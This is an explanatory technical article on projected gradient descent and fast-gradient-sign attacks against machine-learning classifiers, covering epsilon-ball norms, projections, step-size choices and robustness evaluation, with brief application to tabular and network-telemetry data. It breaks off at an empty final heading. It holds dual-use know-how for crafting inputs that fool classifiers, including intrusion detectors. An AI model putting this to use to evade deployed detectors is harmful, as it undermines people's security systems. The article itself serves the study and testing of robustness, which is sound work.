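# Projected gradient descent attacks and the epsilon ball, from images to tables and telemetry

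## Adversarial examples and the one-step gradient attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a widely used way to find such inputs when the attacker can look inside the model. It changes the input in many small steps, uses the slope of the model's error to choose the direction of each step, and keeps the result within a fixed distance of the original. That distance is called the budget, written ε (epsilon), and the set of all inputs within it is the epsilon ball. Researchers developed PGD on photographs and handwritten digits, where every input is a grid of brightness values on one common scale. Bank records, network logs and sensor readings lack a common scale, and researchers now attack models of those too. PGD grew out of a simpler attack that takes a single step.

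### The model, its loss and the input gradient

A classifier is a function that takes a list of n numbers, x, and returns one of several labels. Most neural-network classifiers compute a score for each label, turn the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and return the most probable label. The loss, L, measures how badly the model did on an input with a known true label, y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a single correct label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that label. A probability of 0.9 on the correct label gives a loss of about 0.1, and 0.01 gives about 4.6.

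Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to adjust those weights and reduce the loss. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL. This gradient is a list of n slopes, one for each input number. If the third slope is +2, raising the third input by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the weight gradients in training, can also compute these slopes in one forward and one backward pass through the network.

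Nothing here requires an image. Tabular data are records in rows and columns, where each column has its own meaning and unit. Telemetry is measurement that equipment records and sends automatically, such as a pump's pressure every second or a router's summary of each connection. Two invented rows:

| Kind of data | Example row |
|---|---|
| Tabular: a loan application | age 41; yearly income €52,000; loan €12,000; open credit lines 3; owns home: no |
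| Telemetry: one network connection | start 14:03:10; protocol TCP; duration 2.4 s; packets 18; bytes 9,600; bytes per second 4,000 |

A neural network that reads a row of network telemetry has an input gradient, just as an image model does. But a change of 0.01, which is faint in a pixel, is meaningless in a packet count, and changing the byte count also changes the bytes per second.

### What the attacker knows and wants

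The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which is the closest thing the field has to an official vocabulary. The March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), first separates attacks by when they happen. Poisoning attacks corrupt a model during training, while evasion attacks modify the inputs to a trained model without changing the model itself. PGD and its one-step predecessor are both evasion attacks.

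On 9 November 2026 NIST opened a draft successor to the 2025 edition for comment until 18 December. The draft (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026) keeps the title *Adversarial Machine Learning* and lists evasion among its keywords. However, the emphasis has moved to attacks against agentic systems, according to NIST's announcement (NIST, 2026), which also uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the earlier edition had "AI". The 2025 edition is the latest final text, and its terms for an attacker's knowledge are the ones in common use.

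A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and weights, and can use this knowledge to compute gradients. Vassilev and colleagues justify this strong assumption as a way to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most submit inputs and read the labels or confidence scores. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries. A gray-box attacker knows part of the model, for instance the architecture but not the weights.

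An attacker who lacks the target's gradients can use a transfer attack, which means training a substitute model, running a white-box attack on it, and trying the resulting inputs on the target. This works to the extent that different models make the same mistakes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues measured this overlap on handwritten digits in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Digits altered to fool one small network caused a second network of a different size to err 20.3% of the time, while digits altered to fool the second caused the first to err 6.6% of the time. Random noise of larger average size caused no errors in either network, so even the 6.6% reflects something the two networks share.

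Real attackers often do not use gradient methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing page detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of optimisation. Defenders can use a gradient attack to learn what a fully informed attacker could do, but this may be quite far from what the usual attacker does.

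Attacks can also be untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants a particular one. The difference matters more when there are many labels. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that an untargeted attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, may only make the model confuse two breeds of sled dog. They therefore also targeted the label that the model considered least likely for each image, which produced mistakes more like calling a dog an airplane.

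The usual score for a model under such an attack is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a given attack with a given budget. If a model classifies 950 of 1,000 test inputs correctly and an attack turns 600 of those into errors, its robust accuracy is 35%. This is an upper estimate, because no gradient attack is guaranteed to find an adversarial example where one exists, and a stronger attack within the same budget could cause errors on some of the remaining 350 inputs.

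### One step along the gradient

Evasion attacks predate deep learning. By 2004 researchers had shown how to get past linear spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently applied gradient optimisation to the problem. One of them, Szegedy and colleagues, coined the term "adversarial examples". They framed the attack as a search for the smallest change r to an image x, measured by Euclidean length, such that the model gives x + r a chosen wrong label and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they approximated it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, trying different trade-offs between a small change and a low loss on the wrong label. The altered photographs looked unchanged to a person, but a leading network of the time labelled all the examples shown in the paper as ostriches.

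The search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a formula, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and the derivation takes only a few lines. Write δ for the perturbation, the change added to x, and g for the input gradient at x. If the loss were a straight-line function near x, then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

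Now let the budget limit each coordinate separately, so that no δᵢ exceeds ε in size (the l∞ norm, one of several ways to measure a perturbation). No term in the sum mixes two coordinates, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ without regard to the others. The best choice is to move up by the full ε where the slope is positive and down by the full ε where it is negative. Each coordinate then adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss, and the attacked input is

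x + ε·sign(∇ₓL),

where sign turns every positive slope into +1 and every negative slope into −1. The sizes of the slopes have dropped out: a coordinate with a tiny slope moves exactly as far as one with a huge slope. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the step, to bring that loss down.

The formula is exact for a linear model. Suppose a classifier computes a score s = w·x + b, with one weight per input and a constant b, and answers "yes" when s is positive. If the true answer is "yes", the loss falls steadily as s rises, so the attacker does the most harm by lowering s as far as possible. The perturbation changes the score by exactly w·δ, and the FGSM step produces the largest decrease the budget permits, which is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

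With three weights, b = 0 and ε = 0.1, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Weight | Original input | Change | New input | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.20 |
| −1 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.7 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.05 |

The absolute weights add up to 3.5, so the score drops by 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35, from 0.10 to −0.25, and the classifier's answer changes. However, this input was close to the decision boundary, and a change of 0.1 is noticeable.

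With a thousand inputs, weights of average size 0.5, and a budget of 0.01 per input, an attack can shift the score by up to 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 5. A logistic model, which converts the score to a probability along an S-shaped curve, assigns a 98% probability of "yes" to an input with a score of 4. The attack can lower that score to −1 and the probability to 27%. With only three inputs, the same budget and average weight would shift the score by at most 0.015. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule as εmn, where ε is the budget, m is the average size of the weights, and n is the number of inputs. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs even though the largest change to any one input stays the same.

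Random noise of the same size shifts the score much less, because its effects mostly cancel. If all thousand weights have size 0.5 and each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.16, roughly a thirtieth of the shift an attacker gets by matching each change to the sign of its weight. Szegedy and colleagues found the same contrast in experiments on handwritten digits. Noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable left about half of them correctly classified, whereas adversarial changes around a sixteenth of that size made the targeted network misclassify them every time.

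Goodfellow and colleagues tested the formula on a logistic model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1. People could still read the digits after a change of a quarter of the brightness range because the images are nearly pure black and white. On the full set of ten digits, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered with the same ε, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

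A budget can only be interpreted if its scale is known. Kurakin and colleagues measure brightness from 0 to 255, so their ε of 16 is 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kim (2020) tells users of *Torchattacks*, a software library of attacks, to rescale all inputs to the 0–1 range, and a typical image budget in the library's examples is 8/255.

### Where the straight line gives out

An FGSM attacker measures the slope of the loss at one point and takes a single step of the full size ε, but a neural network's slope changes along the way. Suppose the loss along the chosen direction is 1 + 4t − 20t², where t is the distance travelled. The slope at the start is 4, so for ε = 0.3 the straight-line estimate of the loss is 2.2. The actual loss there is 0.4, lower than the 1.0 at which the attacker began. The attacker stepped past the peak of 1.2 at t = 0.1, well inside the ball.

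With many inputs there is a second problem. Partway through the step, the slopes for some inputs may change sign, and moving those inputs further then works against the attack. FGSM can't correct for this because it computes the gradient once and moves by a fixed amount, which is why *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) criticizes it for exploring too little of the ball.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks whose input space divides into regions, where the output is exactly linear within each region and the slope changes at the boundaries. The path from an original image to its FGSM version crossed many regions, generally more than a path in a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind Goodfellow's linear explanation of adversarial examples. The result does rule out exact linearity, but a path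 can cross many boundaries while the slope barely changes at any of them. For undefended models and easy perturbation budgets, a straight-line estimate good enough to fool a network on nine digits in ten cannot be far wrong.

Increasing the budget gives better evidence that the one-step attack misses peaks. A larger ball contains every smaller one, so a perfect attacker can never do worse with more budget. *SORA* (2026) reports that accuracy under FGSM follows a smooth but non-monotonic curve as ε increases. Wherever accuracy rises, the attack has missed adversarial examples inside the ball. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, also found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the initial gradient, which a single step along that gradient could not reach.

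The remedy was to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues did this in 2016 with what they called the "basic iterative method", which moved each pixel by one brightness level at a time and clipped any pixel that strayed more than ε from its original value. They compared it with FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the model's accuracy at the smallest values of ε, but the attack hardly improved until ε passed 32 on the 0–255 scale, when the noise was also starting to make the images hard for people to recognize. The iterative method reduced accuracy more than FGSM at every ε below 48, with much finer changes to the images. Many of the altered images still fooled the model after the researchers printed them and photographed the prints with a phone.

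Mądry and colleagues gave the loop its present name in 2017, when they pointed out that it was essentially projected gradient descent, a standard method of constrained optimisation, applied to the negative of the loss. They also supplied the framing that most later work uses. Attacking a model means solving

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ in S,

where S is the set of perturbations that the attacker may use. FGSM is then a one-step attempt at this maximisation and PGD a many-step attempt, while a defender trains the weights to keep the maximum low. The formula leaves S open. For images, Mądry and colleagues chose an l∞ ball as a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person", and remarked that better notions of similarity were a matter for future research.

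## The epsilon ball and how a point is projected back into it

A single FGSM step of size ε ends on the edge of the ball, but multiple steps can go outside it. After each step, PGD therefore replaces the current perturbation with the nearest one in the ball, an operation called projection and written Π. The shape of the ball and the calculation of the projection both depend on how the attacker measures the perturbation's size.

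### Four measures and the shapes they give

Take the perturbation δ = (0.9, −0.5, 0.1), which changes three inputs. Its size depends on the measure:

| Measure | What it computes | Size of δ | Ball in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | the largest single change | 0.9 | a cube |
| l2 | the square root of the sum of squared changes | 1.034 | a sphere with its interior |
| l1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 1.5 | an octahedron, with its points on the axes |
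| l0 | the number of inputs changed | 3 | the three axes (one change) or the three planes through them (two changes) |

The l1 and l2 measures come from the formula (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with p set to 1 or 2, and the l∞ measure is the formula's limit as p goes to infinity. The l0 count is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation doubles its size in the other three measures but does not change the count. The l0 budget is a whole number, k.

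For the same ε, the l1 ball lies inside the l2 ball, which lies inside the l∞ ball. The difference in volume grows quickly with the number of inputs. With three inputs, the l1 ball is an octahedron that fills a sixth of the l∞ ball, which is a cube. With ten inputs, the l1 ball fills less than a three-millionth of the l∞ ball.

In practice researchers choose a different ε for each norm. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, give 8/255 as the standard budget for l∞ and 0.5 for l2, and use 12 for l1. Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. At a corner of the l∞ ball, all n values have moved by the full ε, so the corner's l2 distance from the original image is ε√n. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, that is 1.74, about three and a half times the l2 budget. The l1 distance is 96, eight times the l1 budget. But an l2 attacker may change a single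 value by 0.5, sixteen times the l∞ limit, and an l1 attacker may change twelve values from 0 to 1. None of the three balls contains another, so robust accuracy in one norm can't be read as robust accuracy in another.

### The four projections

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) gives the standard steps and projections for l∞, l2 and l1. Each projection moves a point outside the ball to the nearest point in it, measured by straight-line distance whichever norm defines the ball. With ε = 0.6, for example, δ = (0.9, −0.5, 0.1) lies outside all three balls.

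For l∞, the projection clips the change in each coordinate separately. Any change above ε becomes ε, any change below −ε becomes −ε, and the rest stay as they are. The result is (0.6, −0.5, 0.1).

For l2, the nearest point in the ball lies on the straight line back to the original input. The projection multiplies every coordinate of the perturbation by ε divided by the perturbation's length, here 0.6/1.034 = 0.58, and gives about (0.522, −0.290, 0.058). The perturbation's direction stays the same.

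The l1 projection, known as soft-thresholding, shrinks every coordinate by the same amount, λ, and stops at zero. The surviving coordinates must shrink equally because the squared distance grows faster the more a coordinate has already moved. If one had shrunk more than another, shrinking it slightly less and the other slightly more would bring the result closer to δ. The correct λ makes the remaining sizes add up to ε. If all three coordinates survived, their sizes, which add up to 1.5, would have to lose 0.9 in total, so λ would be 0.3, which would push the third coordinate past zero. With two survivors, the sizes add up to 1.4 and must lose 0.8, so λ = 0.4 and the result is (0.5, −0.1, 0). With thousands of inputs, a program sorts the sizes first and then applies the same test to find how many survive.

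With an l0 budget of k changes, the projection keeps the k entries largest in absolute value and sets the others to zero, so k = 2 gives (0.9, −0.5, 0). The set of allowed points is not convex, so a straight line between two of them can leave the set. With k = 1, for example, (0.9, 0, 0) and (0, 0.9, 0) are both allowed, but the point halfway between them changes two inputs. A small change in a point can therefore cause a large change in its projection. With the same budget, (0.50, 0.49, 0) projects to (0.50, 0, 0), while (0.49, 0.50, 0) projects to (0, 0.50, 0).

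### The step that goes with each ball

The sign step raises a straight-line loss the most under an l∞ budget, and each of the other norms has its own best step. Suppose the slopes of the loss are g = (2, −1, 0.5) and a step may have size α = 0.1:

| Norm | Best step | Step for these slopes | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | move every coordinate by α, following the sign of its slope | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.35 |
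| l2 | move along the gradient, rescaled to length α | (0.087, −0.044, 0.022) | 0.23 |
| l1 | move only the coordinate with the steepest slope | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.20 |

For l0, the attacker also picks the coordinates with the steepest slopes, but the l0 constraint limits only how many coordinates change, so the valid range of the input has to limit how far each one moves. All of these are steepest-ascent steps. Plain gradient ascent would instead add a multiple of the raw gradient, but Maini and colleagues explain that raw gradients at ordinary inputs are typically too small for efficient progress.

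*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) dismisses the choice of norm as a technical point of little practical importance, except that it determines the direction to move in. That direction can matter a great deal. Suppose the loss has a slope of 1 along 100 of 10,000 inputs and a slope of 0.01 along the rest. Inside a small l2 ball, a step along the gradient raises the loss by about 10ε. A sign step that the projection then scales back to the ball raises it by only about 2ε, because nearly all of its length is along inputs that hardly affect the loss. In an l∞ ball, the gradient step is the worse choice. The 9,900 shallow slopes supply half of the available gain, but a gradient step moves those inputs a hundred times more slowly than the steep ones. The projection has less to undo when it uses the same norm as the step.

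The l1 step changes only one coordinate at a time, which is slow. SLIDE, an l1 version of PGD that Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh published in 2019, instead moves the 1% of coordinates with the steepest slopes. Maini and colleagues draw a random number between 5 and 20 at each step and divide the step equally among that many coordinates. They also skip any coordinate that has already reached the end of its valid range, since the attack could otherwise keep choosing it and never move.

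### The valid input range as a second constraint

Pixels must also stay between 0 and 1, so the allowed set is the overlap of the ball and a box. If the original input is x = (0.6, 0.7, 0.5), the first coordinate can rise by only 0.4, and neither of the others comes near a limit.

| Norm | Projection onto the ball | The same, then clipped to the range | Nearest point in the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
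| l∞ | (0.6, −0.5, 0.1) | (0.4, −0.5, 0.1) | (0.4, −0.5, 0.1) |
| l2 | (0.522, −0.290, 0.058) | (0.4, −0.290, 0.058) | (0.4, −0.439, 0.088) |
| l1 | (0.5, −0.1, 0) | (0.4, −0.1, 0) | (0.4, −0.2, 0) |

For l∞, applying the two clips in either order gives the nearest allowed point. Each constraint restricts each coordinate of the perturbation to an interval, so together they restrict it to the overlap, from the larger of −ε and −xᵢ to the smaller of ε and 1 − xᵢ. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) proves this and shows that it fails for l2. Clipping after the l2 projection always gives an allowed point, but usually not the nearest one. In the example, the clipped perturbation has length 0.50, although 0.6 is available.

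Clipping first and rescaling second also gives an allowed point, here (0.370, −0.463, 0.093). This point has the full allowed length and is slightly closer to δ, at a distance of 0.53 instead of 0.54. The true nearest point is 0.50 away. Liang and colleagues found that this order gave a much better approximation in their experiments, and AutoAttack, a widely used package of attacks, follows it. A related problem arises when a researcher wants noise of an exact size, because clipping shortens the noise and scaling it back up causes more clipping, which shortens it again. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) gives an algorithm that finds the right scale directly.

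The box matters most for l1, because an l1 budget is large enough to push single pixels to black or white. Croce and Hein prove that projecting and then clipping never gives a perturbation with a larger l1 norm than the exact projection, and often gives a smaller one. They simulated PGD updates on random inputs. When an update changed fewer than about 50 coordinates, the exact projection stayed on the surface of the ball, while the clipped version ended up far inside it. SLIDE changes 31 coordinates at a time on CIFAR-10, so it rarely reached large parts of the allowed set.

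The exact projection takes only slightly more computation. It also uses soft-thresholding, but it clips each coordinate to its range and chooses λ so that the absolute values of the results add up to ε. In the example, the first coordinate is clipped to 0.4, which leaves 0.2 for the second, so λ = 0.3. Croce and Hein show that the computing time grows with the number of inputs in the same way as for the plain l1 projection.

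The box also changes the best l1 step. The attacker pushes the steepest coordinate to the edge of its range, then the next steepest, until the budget runs out. A random pixel can move by half the brightness range on average, so a budget of 12 covers about 25 coordinates, while the textbook step moves only one.

Replacing SLIDE's clipped projection with the exact one improved the attack slightly. Croce and Hein's attack, which also adapts the number of coordinates and the step size as it runs, did considerably better. On a network trained against l2 attacks, SLIDE left 32.3% of images correctly classified after 100 steps, while Croce and Hein's attack left 27.1%.

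Croce and Hein also ran a stronger suite of attacks on models with published l1 results. One model that its developers had reported as 59.6% robust came out at 7.6%, and another, which they had to retrain from the developers' code, fell from 81.2% to 15.1%. Most of the gap in both cases came from weak original evaluations, not from the projection, because SLIDE with ten restarts already brought the models down to 13.9% and 19.9%.

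*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) keeps the l1 budget and the pixel range and adds a third constraint, a cap on the change to any single value. The cap only narrows each coordinate's interval, so the projection is still a soft threshold followed by a clip. The total size of the change falls steadily as λ rises, so the program finds λ by halving the interval that must contain it 32 times.

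Their most useful experiment compares applying this projection at every step with running an uncapped attack to the end and then clipping the finished perturbation. Both methods produce perturbations that obey the same limits. On CIFAR-10, with an l1 budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255, an adaptive version of PGD that applied the cap throughout fooled the network on 92.2% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 46.7% for the late clip. For an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, the figures were 91.9% and 3.8%. Clipping at the end discards the budget above the cap, which an attacker who meets the limit during the search can move to other pixels.

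### Robustness to several norms at once

A defender can train a model on perturbed inputs, computed afresh against its current weights, and this is called adversarial training. Usually the perturbations come from a single ball. Maini and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models this way and tested each with several attacks per norm, using budgets of 0.03 for l∞, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly:

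| Trained against | No attack | l∞ attacks | l2 attacks | l1 attacks | All attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| l2 | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| l1 | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| all three | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

The l∞ model loses two-thirds of its robust accuracy when the attacker switches to l1. The l1 model is not robust even within the l1 ball it was trained on. It classified 69.1% of images correctly under the PGD attack used in its training, but its accuracy collapsed under other l1 attacks.

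The model in the last row was trained with a modified PGD that tries the l∞, l2 and l1 steps at every iteration, each with its own projection, and keeps whichever raises the loss most. Simpler combinations did worse against all the attacks together. Training on the most damaging of three separately computed perturbations gave 34.9%, and training on all three gave 40.6%. Croce and Hein later measured 46.5% under l1 attacks for the model trained with the modified PGD, below the 53% originally reported. The combined score is probably slightly too high as well.

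In *Parameter-Saving Adversarial Training*, Gong, Dong and colleagues (2023) cite a theorem by Tramèr and Boneh that a model robust to l∞ attacks cannot also do well against l1 attacks. They therefore train a specialist for each norm, use small networks to generate the specialists' weights to save space, and take the prediction of the specialist that is most confident about the input. On CIFAR-10, though, Maini and colleagues' single combined model lost less than three points to the specialist against l∞ attacks and did slightly better than the specialist against l2 attacks. At these budgets, the conflict between norms looks milder than the theorem suggests.

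### What the ball stands for

The algorithm does not require the ball to correspond to anything meaningful. In image research, the ball serves as a proxy for visual similarity, and one argument for l∞ is that a digital sensor rounds away very small changes. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives a different argument using handwritten digits. Two digits from different classes can differ in only 91 pixels and lie 3.21 apart in l2. Noise that shifts each of the 784 pixels by 0.3 leaves a digit readable but moves it 8.4 in l2, so an l2 ball wide enough to hold the noisy copy also holds a different digit. In l∞, the noisy copy is only 0.3 away, while the other digit is 0.996 away. Goodfellow concedes that uniform noise makes the other norms look bad and that l0 and l1 can do better in other examples.

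*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects that closeness in these norms may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. It isn't necessary because a slight shift or rotation is nearly invisible but changes many pixels a lot. For example, shifting a pattern of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel changes every pixel by the full range. It isn't sufficient because a small change can remove an edge that people rely on. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) describes both kinds of case. Another difficulty, shown by the l1 experiments with a cap, is that one budget can cover very different pictures. On a set of ImageNet photographs, a cap of 4/255 reduced a learned measure of visible difference by about 68% while the attack kept 95% of its success.

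Researchers seem to have adopted the proxy largely out of habit. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reviewed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 used these norms. Half of the 27 used them because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception. The rest gave no justification.

A better proxy is hard to find. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) replaces the ball with a limit on LPIPS, a distance that compares a neural network's internal activations on the two images, with weights fitted to human judgements. But an attacker can fool that network too. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that imperceptible changes often reversed which of two images such measures rated as more like a third. The 2019 review of norms also cautions against deep-network representations, along with two other alternatives it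 tested. Liang and colleagues note that a general distance of this kind usually has no projection formula, so ordinary PGD cannot use it.

Defenders of the ball mostly accept that it is a poor model of sight. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call the norm-bounded attacker "highly limited" but value the definition for its precision. A single example can refute the claim that no l∞ perturbation of 8/255 changes a model's answer, whereas the claim that a model resists small changes is too vague to refute until someone defines "small". They add that a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, though one that withstands every attack inside the ball may still fail outside it.

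That last argument holds if real attackers can make such small changes. Someone who uploads an image can alter every pixel, but someone who sends network traffic cannot send 18.3 packets. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asks that work claiming a security purpose give at least one plausible real case in which the attacker would face the stated limits. Carlini and colleagues let the limits vary with the task. They suggest counting changes with l0 when features are binary. For malware, they point out that the change need not be small, provided the altered program still does its damage.

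## The multi-step attack, iteration by iteration

PGD puts the gradient step and the projection into a loop, usually with random starts and restarts added.

### The algorithm

The version below uses an l∞ budget ε, a step size α, T steps per run and R runs. The random start, step and projection take different forms for l2 or l1, but their order stays the same.

1. Start at random. Draw each coordinate of the perturbation δ uniformly between −ε and ε, and clip x + δ to the valid input range.
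2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, x + δ.
3. Take a signed step. Add α to each coordinate of δ with a positive slope and subtract α from each with a negative slope.
4. Project. Clip each coordinate of δ to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Clip x + δ to the valid range again.
6. Keep the best point. If the loss is the highest so far, store the point. If the model now gives a wrong label, an untargeted attack has succeeded and can stop.
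7. Repeat from item 2 until the run has taken T steps.
8. Restart from a new random point, up to R runs in all, and return the best point from any of them.

Items 2 to 5 are usually written as a single update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

Mądry and colleagues write the gradient in this formula without the index t, but the attacker has to recompute it at each new point. Otherwise every step would have the same signs, and a run from the original input could get no further than the corner of the ball that FGSM reaches.

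FGSM takes one gradient computation per input, while 20 runs of 100 steps take 2,000. Item 6 adds almost no computation, because the next gradient computation produces the loss at the new point anyway.

The basic iterative method of 2016 is PGD without the random start. Kim distinguishes the two attacks this way in *Torchattacks*, although the library's first code example for PGD turns the random start off. One reason for a random start is that some models have gradients that are close to zero or point in a useless direction at ordinary inputs, even though adversarial examples exist nearby. This is called gradient masking, and starting a short distance from the original input may avoid it.

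Descriptions of PGD often leave out item 6 and return the last point, which is risky with a fixed step size. For example, the earlier one-dimensional loss 1 + 4t − 20t² peaks at t = 0.1. Starting from t = 0 with α = 0.15, the attack moves to 0.15, where the slope is negative, then moves back to 0 and repeats the cycle indefinitely. The loss alternates between 1.15 and 1.0, so a run with an even number of steps ends where it started.

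*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) saves computing time by detecting such cycles. The program stores a short fingerprint of each perturbation and ends the run if a fingerprint recurs. An attack with a fixed step and no memory of earlier gradients repeats the same moves once it returns to an earlier point, so further steps cannot produce a new result.

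### A worked example

Suppose an attacker may change each of two inputs by up to ε = 1, and the loss depends on the changes u and v as

J(u, v) = u − 0.2v + uv.

The slope for u is 1 + v, and the slope for v is u − 0.2. Lowering v therefore helps while u is below 0.2, and raising it helps once u is above 0.2.

At the centre of the box the slopes are 1 and −0.2. FGSM follows these signs all the way to (1, −1), where J is only 0.2. PGD with α = 0.5, also started from the centre to make the comparison simple, does the following:

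| Step | Slopes for u and v | Point after the step | Point after projection | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.2 | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.3 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1, 0.8 | (1.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.5, 0.8 | (1.5, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.8 |

PGD's first step moves v the wrong way, as FGSM does, but the second gradient corrects it. The final value of 1.8 is the maximum in the box. J changes linearly with each variable when the other is fixed, so its maximum must lie at a corner, and the other three corners give 0.2, 0.2 and −2.2.

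With α = 0.15, four steps go through (0.15, −0.15), (0.3, −0.3) and (0.45, −0.15) and end at (0.6, 0), where J is 0.6. The signs were as informative as before, but four steps of 0.15 can move each coordinate by at most 0.6, so the attacker searched a box of half-width 0.6 while claiming a budget of 1.

The same function shows why restarts matter. Suppose a random start lands on (−0.8, −0.9), where the slopes are 0.1 and −1. With α = 0.5, the first step and its projection lead to (−0.3, −1). There the slope for u is exactly zero and the slope for v points out of the box, so the run stays put with J = 0.2. If the steps are very small, every start with u + v below −0.8 ends on this edge. These starts fill 18% of the box, so three independent random starts would all fail about once in 170 attempts.

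### How far the steps can travel

In an l∞ attack, T steps of size α move a coordinate by at most T·α. If the attack starts at the original input and T·α is below ε, it searches only a smaller box inside the ε ball. With a random start, T·α must be at least 2ε to guarantee that the attack can reach every part of the ball, because a coordinate's perturbation may start at −ε when the best value is +ε.

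Published settings for image attacks vary a good deal:

| Attack | ε | α | T | T·α divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, photographs, 0–255 scale | 16 | 1 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Mądry and colleagues, handwritten digits, 0–1 scale | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training, 0–255 scale | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1.75 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 hardest test, 0–255 scale | 8 | 2 | 20 | 5 |
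| Mądry and colleagues, tests at other budgets | any | 2.5ε/100 | 100 | 2.5 |

Kurakin and colleagues set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, a rule of thumb that gives just about enough steps to reach the edge of the ball from the original image. The digits in the second row come from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. Forty steps of 0.01 cover a distance of 0.4, which is enough to reach the edge from the centre. But from a uniform random start, a third of the pixels begin more than 0.4 from a given edge of their range, so the attack cannot always move them there. On CIFAR-10, the training attack cannot reach a given edge for an eighth of the values.

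When Mądry and colleagues later tested their networks at many budgets, they avoided this problem by making the step size proportional to ε. They chose the factor 2.5 so that every run could reach the edge of the ball from any starting point and still move along it.

Code examples can spread bad settings. Two of the l2 examples in Kim's guide to *Torchattacks* stop well short of the edge of the epsilon ball. One allows a perturbation of length 1.0 but takes only two steps of 0.2 from the original input. The other allows 0.3 but takes seven steps of 0.01, for a total of 0.07. The examples illustrate the syntax, but a user who copied their settings would get a robustness score that is too high.

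Steps can also be too large. A coordinate that starts at the original value can only stop at multiples of α from that value or at a limit, so a large α jumps over peaks between these positions. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. They added momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next one. At every step size, the loss tended to level off below the best value they found. They also compared three step sizes on 43 models. ε/4 was most often the best, but 2ε worked best on some models with masked gradients. Their own attack changes the step size as it runs.

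### A search that never used its budget

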